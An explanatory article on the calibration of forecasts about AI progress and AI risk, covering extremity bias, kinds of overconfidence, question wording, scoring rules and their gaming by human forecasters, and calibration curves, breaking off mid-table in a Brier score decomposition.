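# Calibration of expert forecasts on AI safety questions and the extremity bias in probability judgements

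## What calibration, extremity and overconfidence mean

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events. Her forecasts at 20% are calibrated if about twenty of the events happen, but not if forty do.

AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, relies unusually heavily on forecasts. Researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so they ask AI scientists, practised forecasters and traders for probabilities. Whether those probabilities deserve trust depends partly on their calibration in general and partly on whether they lie too close to 0% or 100%. People who think the probabilities are too extreme usually call the fault overconfidence. They may be right, but the word covers several things that need separate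 tests.

### Calibration and discrimination

It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, in an example that Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) use in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. Imagine a forecaster there who says 10% every single day. Over the years rain falls on about a tenth of the days to which she gave 10%, so she is calibrated. She is also no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. All she ever reports is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind happen. What she lacks is discrimination, the capacity of forecasts to separate events that happen from events that do not. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, make the same point with a baseball fan who gives every team a 50% chance in every game. (They and many others say "resolution" for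 discrimination. Here that word means the settling of a question once its outcome is known.)

The opposite case is a forecaster who separates likely events from unlikely ones well but gives them the wrong probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated the probability that it would solve each of 87 open geometry problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10%).

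| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A mathematician short of time should still start near the top of the list, even though the stated probabilities are unreliable. When one solved and one unsolved problem are picked at random, the solved one has the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

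The model's probabilities all erred in the same direction. In a directional error, the probabilities for one kind of outcome are all too low or all too high. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly can make this error on every question about AI progress at once. Directional error is easy to confuse with extremity, which is how far a probability is from 50% in either direction.

### Extremity, and where to measure it from

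Important differences between probabilities near 0% or 100% can look small in percentage points. Moving from 1% to 0.1% cuts a risk to a tenth but changes it by less than one percentage point. Researchers therefore often work in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On that scale, 10% is about −2.2, 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2, 99% is about 4.6 and 99.9% is about 6.9. The step from 1% to 0.1% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%, which seems about right for planning around rare disasters.

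Extremity is the distance of a stated probability from some reference probability, called the pivot. It can be measured without knowing the outcome. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans about coming games. Some saw a single date on which the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons, while the others saw the same date listed with two more games between the same teams. The first group gave the Bulls a 72% chance on average, and the second group gave them 63%. The first group's answers were also more extreme, lying an average of 21 percentage points from one-half, compared with 14 for the second group. Finding out whether either group was *too* extreme would require the results of many games.

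The pivot is usually either 50% or the base rate, and the choice can change which of two forecasts counts as more extreme. In the Phoenix example, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast if the pivot is the base rate of 10%, which Lichtendahl and colleagues use. It is less extreme if the pivot is 50%, as in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). The choice can also reverse the direction of a correction. Forecasters who combine several opinions often extremize the result, which means they move the average forecast away from the pivot. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) considers a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Extremizing lowers that forecast towards zero if the pivot is 50% but raises it if the pivot is the base rate, and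 the paper argues that it should be raised.

Weather records provide a base rate for rain, but there is none for a catastrophe caused by AI. People can therefore disagree about the direction in which a 5% forecast of one is extreme. It is a fairly firm "no" if measured from 50%, but it expresses considerable alarm if measured from, say, 1%.

Extreme forecasts can be calibrated. A person who gives 99% to each of 100 events, of which 99 happen, is both extreme and calibrated. Extremity bias here means a pattern in which stated probabilities lie farther from the pivot than outcomes justify, whatever the cause. For example, forecasts show extremity bias around 50% if events given 95% happen 80% of the time and events given 5% happen 20% of the time. The opposite pattern, compression, in which stated probabilities lie too close to the pivot, is also common. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts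 to improve their accuracy* notes that forecasters tend to avoid numbers near 0 and 1, and Lichtendahl and colleagues describe the simple average of several people's forecasts as known to be not extreme enough.

The recalibration slope and intercept describe the line that best converts stated log odds into observed log odds. A slope below 1 shows extremity bias, and an intercept other than 0 shows directional error. In the example of 95% and 80%, the slope is a little under a half and the intercept is 0.

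The language model's results on the list of geometry problems are quite different. Between the 50–59% group and the 80–89% group, its stated log odds rose by about 1.5, while the observed log odds rose by about 2.5. That suggests a slope above 1 and an intercept far below 0. The slope is unreliable because one group had only two successes and the other three. But the large overstatement in that study is directional, and a reader who saw only "62% stated, 10% solved" could easily have mistaken it for extremity.

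"Extremity bias" has no settled use in the forecasting literature. In marketing research, it refers to online ratings that cluster at the ends of the scale (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019, *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*; Karaman, 2021, *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*). *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) examines a different "extremity effect", the tendency to attach words such as "possible" or "unlikely" to extreme quantities. When stated probabilities are too extreme, writers on forecasting mostly call this overconfidence, and Tannenbaum and colleagues define overconfidence that way. The term is convenient, but it presumes an explanation for why the probabilities are too extreme.

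### Overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for at least three faults. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, classified the empirical studies and found that roughly 64% dealt with overestimation, which means thinking you did better than you did. A student overestimates her score if she believes she answered five quiz questions correctly when she answered three. About 5% of the studies dealt with overplacement, which means rating yourself too highly against other people. The student overplaces herself if she guesses that she came top when half the class beat her. The remaining 31% or so dealt with overprecision, which means being too certain that your beliefs are correct. Researchers typically test for overprecision by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. Such ranges contain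 the right answer less than half the time.

A person can be far too certain of her judgements (overprecision) while underestimating both her score and her rank, the reverse of the other two faults. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, describe someone who is sure that she scored below 60% in an exam and came last, when she scored 75% and was about average.

For forecasts about AI it is overprecision that matters. A panellist who gives a probability for a major cyberattack is not marking her own exam or comparing herself with her neighbour. Overprecision is also, according to Haran, Moore and Morewedge, the most robust type of overconfidence. So "overconfidence" without qualification will mean holding a belief with more certainty than the evidence justifies. (The language model was judging its own chances of success, which makes its failure a case of overestimation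 as well, and a poor guide to how experts judge events in the world.)

Much of the older evidence does not distinguish between these senses. In the most common design, participants answer a two-option question, for instance whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then state how likely it is that they chose correctly. If that probability is too high, they have both overestimated their performance and been too certain of their belief. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 74% of studies of overestimation use this design. A finding that "people are overconfident" may therefore be about how people judge their own performance, and it need not carry over to an expert's view of the next decade.

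Extremity bias, then, is a pattern in reported numbers, and overconfidence is a fault in belief. Either can occur without the other.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) works through a case in which a flawed scoring rule rewards forecasters for pushing accurate probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The distorted probabilities have an expected score of 0.182, compared with 0.193 for the honest ones, and lower is better. A forecaster who understands such a rule and wants to win may report 97% when she believes, with good reason, that the probability is 90%. Her record will then show extremity bias even though there is nothing wrong with her beliefs.

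Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 90%, and another forecaster feels 98% sure but writes 90% because she dislikes giving extreme numbers. If she does this a hundred times, about ninety of the events happen and she looks perfectly calibrated, although she was too certain every time. The wording of a question can also hide overconfidence. At the end of 2024, a forecaster might have felt almost certain that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, would be between 58% and 62% a year later. Asked whether it would pass 60%, she would have answered 50%, the least extreme probability possible. The score reached 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which is far outside her range.

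### Who makes the forecasts, and about what

Forecasts about AI come mainly from expert panels, forecasting tournaments and superforecasters. An expert panel is a fixed group of specialists who answer questions repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for instance, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises the panel. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers reward accuracy. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, though *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the criteria vary and that the word means the top level of human forecasting, not prophecy.

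In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus as public markets, although people on Metaculus submit probabilities and do not trade. Market prices have a known distortion called the favourite–longshot bias, which is compression rather than extremity bias because unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little.

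The questions themselves fall into three kinds, and they differ a great deal in how soon anyone can check the answers.

Questions about near-term capabilities ask what AI systems will be able to do within a few years, usually measured by a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and researchers can already check some of these forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and Epoch AI compared their answers with what had happened by the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was a score of 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. A median this close to the result is good evidence that the forecasters, as a group, did not greatly overestimate or underestimate progress on that question. It doesn't show whether individual forecasters were too sure of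 their numbers, because testing calibration requires probability forecasts on many questions.

Questions about incidents and safety thresholds ask whether AI will cause a specified harm, or whether a developer will declare that a model has reached a specified level of danger. A few of these have known outcomes. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI raised the first three levels. The persuasion question became void because OpenAI had dropped that category.

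Even the weapons question was hard to resolve. In *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), AI Digest expected to mark it ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its framework in April 2025, but Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes". Three outcomes, one of them disputable, are too few to show whether anyone is calibrated. Most questions about incidents have not reached their deadlines. For example, Metaculus forecasters have given an 80% probability to an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032.

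Questions about long-run catastrophe concern harm on the scale of civilisation, often by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asks whether AI will cause a catastrophe that, within five years, kills more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it advances slowly. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. None of those forecasts has resolved, so nobody can check their calibration.

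An obvious way round this is to identify who does well on short-run questions and trust them on the long-run ones. The best attempt so far comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 experts and superforecasters and 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

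## Writing questions and asking for probabilities

Forecasts can look too extreme because of how other people set up the exercise. The choice of event, the definition of a "yes", the design of the answer box and the prize can each change the probabilities forecasters report without changing what they believe, so it makes sense to check the setup before blaming the forecaster's judgement.

### What counts as a "yes"

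Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding, after the deadline, whether the event happened. If they are vague, forecasters answer different questions. Suppose two people agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030, but one takes "AI can write a novel" to mean any novel, and the other takes it to mean a novel that people would buy. The first might say 99% and the second 5%. Both forecasts may be reasonable, but whichever way the organisers rule, one forecaster will look very overconfident.

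Ambiguity can also pull honest forecasts towards 50%. AI Digest and Epoch AI disagreed on whether OpenAI had raised its risk level for weapons. A forecaster who was 95% sure that OpenAI would raise it, but saw only a 70% chance that the judges would then count it, should have answered about 67%, even though this would make her look underconfident on her record.

Questions about what is possible are harder to settle than questions about what happens. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If no laboratory tries, nobody can say for sure whether a forecast was right, so this definition is a poor basis for measuring calibration, though it works well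 enough for collecting opinions.

### Ladders of thresholds

Even a perfectly clear question can be uninformative if its threshold is in the wrong place. Imagine three forecasters predicting next year's best score on a benchmark. Ana expects about 50% and is fairly unsure. Ben also expects 50% but is twice as sure of it. Carla is as unsure as Ana but expects slower progress, with a score of about 40%. If their beliefs follow bell curves (with standard deviations of 10 points for Ana and Carla and 5 for Ben), they will give these probabilities:

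| Will the score pass... | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%? | 84% | 98% | 50% |
| 45%? | 69% | 84% | 31% |
| 50%? | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 55%? | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| 60%? | 16% | 2% | 2% |

Suppose Ana's beliefs are what the evidence supports. An organiser who asks only about the 60% rung will hear "2%" from both Ben and Carla, and can't tell that Ben is too certain while Carla is too pessimistic about progress. If the organiser asks about every rung, Ben's answers turn out to be too high on the lower rungs and too low on the upper ones, which is extremity bias. Carla's are too low on every rung, which is a directional error. This matters a good deal for AI because people like to ask about impressive milestones, so most questions are about the top of the ladder.

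One published score settles all five rungs of a ladder at once, so five answers on one benchmark are worth little more than a single observation. A proper test needs ladders on many unrelated measures. Respondents also get a hint about which values are plausible from the organiser's choice of rungs. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a tool that avoids this hint by letting forecasters choose their own cut-offs. The organiser names a likelihood, such as 50%, 25% or 1%, and the forecaster gives the number of deaths that fits it.

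### Percentages, odds and "fifty-fifty"

The answer format can affect forecasts far more than the threshold does. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with a "1 in X" chance and saw examples of other events. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, notes that these differ by a factor of 750,000. In log odds, the median fell from about −2.9 to about −16.5, roughly the distance from 50% to 99.9999%.

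The second version changed both the format and the examples. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning now has a reason to give odds longer than 1 in 300,000, which she would not have had with an empty percentage box. To find out which change caused the difference in answers, a researcher would have to give some people percentages with the lightning example and others odds with everyday examples, such as the roll of a die.

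Each format can distort answers, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the considered one. People tend to write percentages as whole numbers, and some forecasting platforms require it, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 5,000 then has to choose between 0%, which is too low, and 1%, which is too high. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers of the "1 in X" format may assume a larger X means a larger risk, and so think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. It recommends giving the same number in several formats. That advice is for people who publish statistics, but a survey could apply it by showing each respondent her answer both as a percentage and as a number of cases per million, and letting her revise it.

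Specialists' and superforecasters' answers probably shift less than the public's, since they have more practice with small probabilities and many already had views on the subject. It is unclear how much less, but even if experience made the ratio a thousand times smaller, a 750-fold difference would remain.

Question writers can avoid asking for tiny probabilities by breaking an event into steps. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest diagrams in which forecasters estimate the chance of an early development, then the chance of each later one given those before it. Three steps at 10% each multiply to 0.1%, so nobody has to estimate 0.1% directly. The danger is that the result depends too much on the number of steps. A respondent who is comfortable writing 10% at every step will give the event a 1 in 1,000 chance if there are three steps and a 1 in 100,000 chance if there are five.

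Some people also write 50% in a percentage box when they mean that they have no idea. If a fifth of respondents do this on a question about a rare disaster and everyone else answers 1%, the median stays at 1% but the average rises to 10.8%, even though nobody meant to report a high risk.

Clear instructions may help. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to occur as not, and that 0% means it is certain never to occur. A separate "don't know" box would probably help more. A ladder of thresholds also helps, because someone who answers 50% at every threshold, from the easiest to the hardest, can't be describing a considered belief about the score.

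### Asking for a year or for a probability

Questions about AI timelines come in two formats. In a fixed-year question, forecasters give the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given year. In a fixed-probability question, they give the year by which the milestone has a given probability of being reached. A forecaster with a settled view should give consistent answers to both.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one of two question formats. Half gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average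 curve reached 50% at 34 years for researchers given dates and at 17 years for those given probabilities.

So whether AI researchers seem to expect this within 20 years depends on the question format. The combined forecast is below 50% for the half of the sample given one format and above 50% for the other half. This gap can easily be mistaken for a directional error. A critic who saw only the fixed-year answers might conclude that AI researchers underrate progress, when the question format caused some of the delay in their forecasts. Grace and colleagues found the same effect in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

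Comparing two groups can't show how far individuals contradict themselves, because each person answers in only one format. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people answered two question sets in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats reversed.

The choice of noun made an even bigger difference in the survey of AI researchers. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines doing every *task*, but not until 2116 for machines being able to take over every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and can't fully explain it. The choice of noun may not be the only cause. Researchers who got the occupations version had to consider four particular jobs first, including surgeon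 and truck driver, and only the tasks version told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, the 69-year gap is a reason not to put much weight on the exact date from any single version.

### Three scenarios for 2030

A dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, concerns both the answer options and what the numbers mean. One of its questions described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each as the best match for what had happened.

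Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and unload the dishwasher. With no option for stagnation, respondents might treat this scenario as the least that could happen and raise all their expectations.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel report, replied under Bouchard's post that because the question asks for the "best matching" scenario, the slow scenario also covers anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that many other questions in the survey have a wider range. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers gave no sign that respondents found the slow scenario demanding, though he agreed that a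 fourth option might have been better. The replies address the logic of the question but not the worry about anchoring, the tendency of answers to drift towards the first figure or description people see. Bouchard is right that nobody can measure this effect from one version of the question. Measuring it would require giving a random half of the panel a second version that includes a stagnation scenario.

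Bouchard later raised a more serious objection. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had actually predicted what share of a panel would vote "rapid". An expert might think there is a 51% chance of a spectacular leap in AI, after which every panellist would vote "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress at all. She would write 100% if she reported the most likely result, but 51% if she reported the average of the possible results, so the same belief can look like total certainty or like a coin toss. Conversely, a respondent who feels sure that the panel will split almost evenly writes three middling numbers and looks uncertain.

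A predicted vote share equals a probability only if the panel will vote nearly unanimously and respondents report averages. Murphy defended the question as a way to reward accuracy on something with no objective answer, but the institute changed its wording by early December 2025. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. These numbers do not belong in a test of the panel's calibration.

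### Scores and prizes that reward exaggeration

Organisers who want honest probabilities try to use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.2625 if she reports 75%.

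A small change to the rule can reverse this. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open and several similar sites averaged the score over only the days a question was open. In their example, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's planned duration and no chance after that. The forecaster reports some probability *x* in the first half and, if nothing has happened by then, 0% in the second.

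If the event happens, the question closes at once, and every day that counts has an error of (1 − *x*)². If it doesn't happen, half of the days have an error of *x*² and the other half have none, so the average is *x*²/2. Her expected score is therefore

0.6 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.4 × *x*²/2.

Reporting an honest 60% gives a score of 0.096 + 0.072 = 0.168. Reporting 75% gives 0.0375 + 0.1125 = 0.15, the best possible score. The easy second half of the question reduces the penalty for wrongly expecting a "yes" but not for wrongly expecting a "no".

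The distortion can be much larger. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year and resolves "no". By Sempere and Lawsen's calculation, the best opening report is 74%, so a forecaster who thinks the event unlikely scores best by calling it likely. On questions of this type the flaw pushes reports upwards whatever the forecaster believes, so across many questions it would produce directional error as well as extremity bias. Questions about AI incidents often have this form, since "Will an AI system cause a given harm before 2030?" can close early only with a "yes". The remedy is to weight each question's score by the fraction of its planned life that it stayed open, so that a question that closes a tenth of the way through counts a tenth as much.

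Good Judgment, which runs Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised it during the US government tournament where superforecasters first became known, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on published findings is small. Still, Good Judgment has recruited superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on its public site, where the flawed rule applied.

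Prizes for rank can distort forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. Suppose the best score wins a prize, and many forecasters all believe and report that an event has a 60% chance. If one of them switches to 100%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.4, but she now has a 60% chance of beating everybody. Only first place wins anything, so she should report 100%. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler proved that this kind of competition distorts reports when there are two forecasters.

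Sempere and Lawsen simulated larger contests, each with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 players:

- ten skilled players who reported honestly
- ten equally skilled players who pushed every probability slightly outwards
- five equally skilled players who took the question closest to 50% and set it at random to 0% or 100%
- ten unskilled players

Over 10,000 runs, the five gamblers were the most likely to finish in the top five. The honest experts were the least likely, behind even the unskilled players. The mix of players is invented, so readers shouldn't take the exact order too seriously, but a contest for the top few places does reward variable scores as well as good ones. This happens even when nobody is trying to game the contest, because people who happen to give extreme answers and get lucky will fill the top of a short leaderboard.

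Asking more questions reduces the problem because luck averages out. In another of the simulations, the incentive to distort a single forecast became much weaker after about ten questions. Organisers can also replace the top prizes with a lottery in which forecasters with better scores get more tickets. But money is only part of the incentive, since the title of superforecaster is also a valuable prize for rank.

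Forecasters can produce extreme-looking records without misreporting any probabilities, simply by choosing which questions to answer. A forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. If she cares about her average, she will skip those questions, and her record will contain only forecasts near 0% and 100%. That record may be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show how she handles uncertain cases. Organisers can prevent this by requiring everyone to answer every question, or by using the crowd's median forecast for any question a forecaster skips.

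The Brier score is proper, but it does little to discourage small errors in the probabilities of very rare events. A forecaster who believes in a 1% risk and rounds it to 0% worsens her expected score by only 0.0001. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer a logarithmic score for existential risks because its penalty is infinite when a forecaster calls something impossible and it then happens. They reject punishing underestimates of catastrophe more than overestimates, because that would reward people for inflating the risk. They would rather give policymakers honest forecasts and let them decide how to weigh the two errors.

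### Paying people to predict each other

Organisers cannot use any of these rules to reward a forecast about 2100 until 2100. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for its long-run questions. Organisers randomly split accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered.

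The method is meant to give each team an incentive to study the question carefully. If its members can't talk to the other team, and they expect that team to work carefully and report honestly, they can best predict its answer by studying the question carefully themselves. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who predicted other forecasters' answers often did as well as people who predicted the events. They also hope that quick feedback will restrain forecasters who make bold, theory-driven claims about distant events because they will never be held accountable for them. If so, the method would reduce extremity bias, though this was still a hypothesis in 2022.

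The argument fails if both teams find an easier way to agree, such as colluding or settling on an obvious number without doing any work. Random assignment and secrecy make collusion harder, but they do less to prevent both teams from settling on a well-known published estimate.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that others lack. A forecaster who has good private reasons to put a risk at 10%, but expects the other team's median to be 3%, will score better by writing 3%. This tends to pull reports towards the expected consensus, so a narrow spread of answers may result from the incentive. Karger and colleagues suggest also asking for the forecaster's own belief, which at least records the 10%, even if she is not rewarded for it in the meantime.

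The most serious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that the two teams may share a misconception. If both put a risk at 1% when the evidence supports 20%, every forecaster earns a perfect score. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and therefore call the method a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as it works on questions that do resolve.

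## Scoring forecasts and testing whether they are too extreme

Suppose a forecaster called Ruth gives fifty events a 10% chance and fifty others a 90% chance. Ten events in the first group happen, and forty in the second. She expected about ten surprises in a hundred questions and got twenty. It takes several calculations to work out how good this record is, whether her probabilities are too extreme, and whether she just had bad luck.

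### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ruth scores 0.01 on each of the 80 questions where the outcome she thought likelier happened, and 0.81 on each of the other 20. Her average is 0.17. It would have been 0.16 if she had said 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 90%, and 0.25 if she had answered 50% to everything.

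The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability Ruth gave to what happened. A 90% forecast scores 0.105 if the event happens and 2.303 if it doesn't, so Ruth averages 0.545. She would have averaged 0.500 if she had said 20% and 80%, and 0.693 if she had said 50% every time. Both scores are proper, and lower is better for both, though some writers reverse the sign.

The two scores lead to the same conclusion about Ruth, but they penalise errors in small probabilities very differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the Brier penalty for a small error depends only on the size of the error, while the logarithmic penalty for an error of a given size also grows as the true probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Her expected Brier score worsens by 0.000081, the same as if she had said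 10.9% when the truth was 10%. Her expected logarithmic score worsens about 33 times as much for the tenfold understatement at 1% as for the slight overstatement at 10%.

The logarithmic score's infinite penalty has a drawback, because one wrong 0% permanently ruins a forecaster's average. MacKay's mathematics department switched to the logarithmic score for its football prediction contests after 2014. Some players put 100% on single outcomes in the last few matches and finished with a score of minus infinity.

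On questions with more than two answers, the Brier and logarithmic scores can also rank forecasters differently. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gave the win a higher probability, but she gets a worse Brier score because she put the whole remaining 45% on a draw. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual result, so hers is better.

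Neither score is very informative unless you know how often the events happened. A forecaster who always gives the base rate *f* has an average Brier score of *f*(1 − *f*). That is 0.25 if half of the events happen, 0.09 if a tenth do and about 0.02 if 2% do. So a score of 0.02 on a list of unlikely AI incidents may show only that the forecaster knew such incidents were rare. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores between tournaments whose events have different frequencies.

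### The calibration curve

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots how often events happened against the probabilities the forecaster gave them. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, where the two are equal. Ruth has only two points. Her 10% forecasts are plotted at 20%, above the diagonal, and her 90% forecasts at 80%, below it. Extremity bias makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, as hers is. Compression makes the curve steeper, and a directional error moves all of it above or below the diagonal.

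Most forecasters use many different probabilities, so analysts usually group similar forecasts into bins and plot one point for each bin. The choice of bins can change the plot a great deal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the three curves looked drastically different. The ten-bin curve had a sharp spike near 25%, which they attributed to a bin with too few forecasts.

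The edges of the bins also matter, because people often answer in round numbers. If the bins are 0–20% and 20–40%, the many answers of exactly 20% could go in either. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calculated its results both ways and averaged them.

Wide bins can hide errors completely, so a 0–10% bin is nearly useless for checking forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose there are 100 forecasts of 1% and 100 forecasts of 9%, and five events happen in each group. In a 0–10% bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 5%, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But the events forecast at 1% happened five times as often as predicted.

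Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend setting the bins from the data, so that nobody has to pick how many to use. Their method assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It starts with a separate bin for each stated probability, in order. Wherever a bin has a lower observed frequency than the bin below it, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until no bins are out of order. Suppose equal numbers of events at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% happen 5%, 25%, 15% and 50% of the time. The bins at 20% and 30% are out of order, so the method merges them into one bin with a frequency of 20%.

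A curve also needs a band that shows how much of its shape could be chance, and there are two kinds. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and covers the results that a calibrated forecaster would usually get. If Ruth's 10% forecasts were calibrated, between one and nine of the fifty events would happen about 97% of the time, so the ten that did happen fall just outside the band. A confidence band lies around the observed results and covers the true frequencies that could plausibly have produced them. For the same fifty forecasts, the 95% band runs from about 11% to 33%. So Ruth's 10% is probably too low, but the right figure could be barely higher or more than three times as high. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands assume independent forecasts, or at least forecasts whose order doesn't matter. Questions about AI often violate this assumption.

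### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate calibration from discrimination within the Brier score. Put forecasts with the same stated probability into groups. Let *N* be the total number of forecasts and *f* the share of all events that happen. For group *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of forecasts, *p*ₖ the stated probability and *f*ₖ the share of events that happen. Then

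Brier score = Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² / *N* − Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² / *N* + *f*(1 − *f*).

The three terms are the calibration error, the discrimination and the uncertainty. For Ruth they work out as follows:

| Term | Events at 10% | Events at 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
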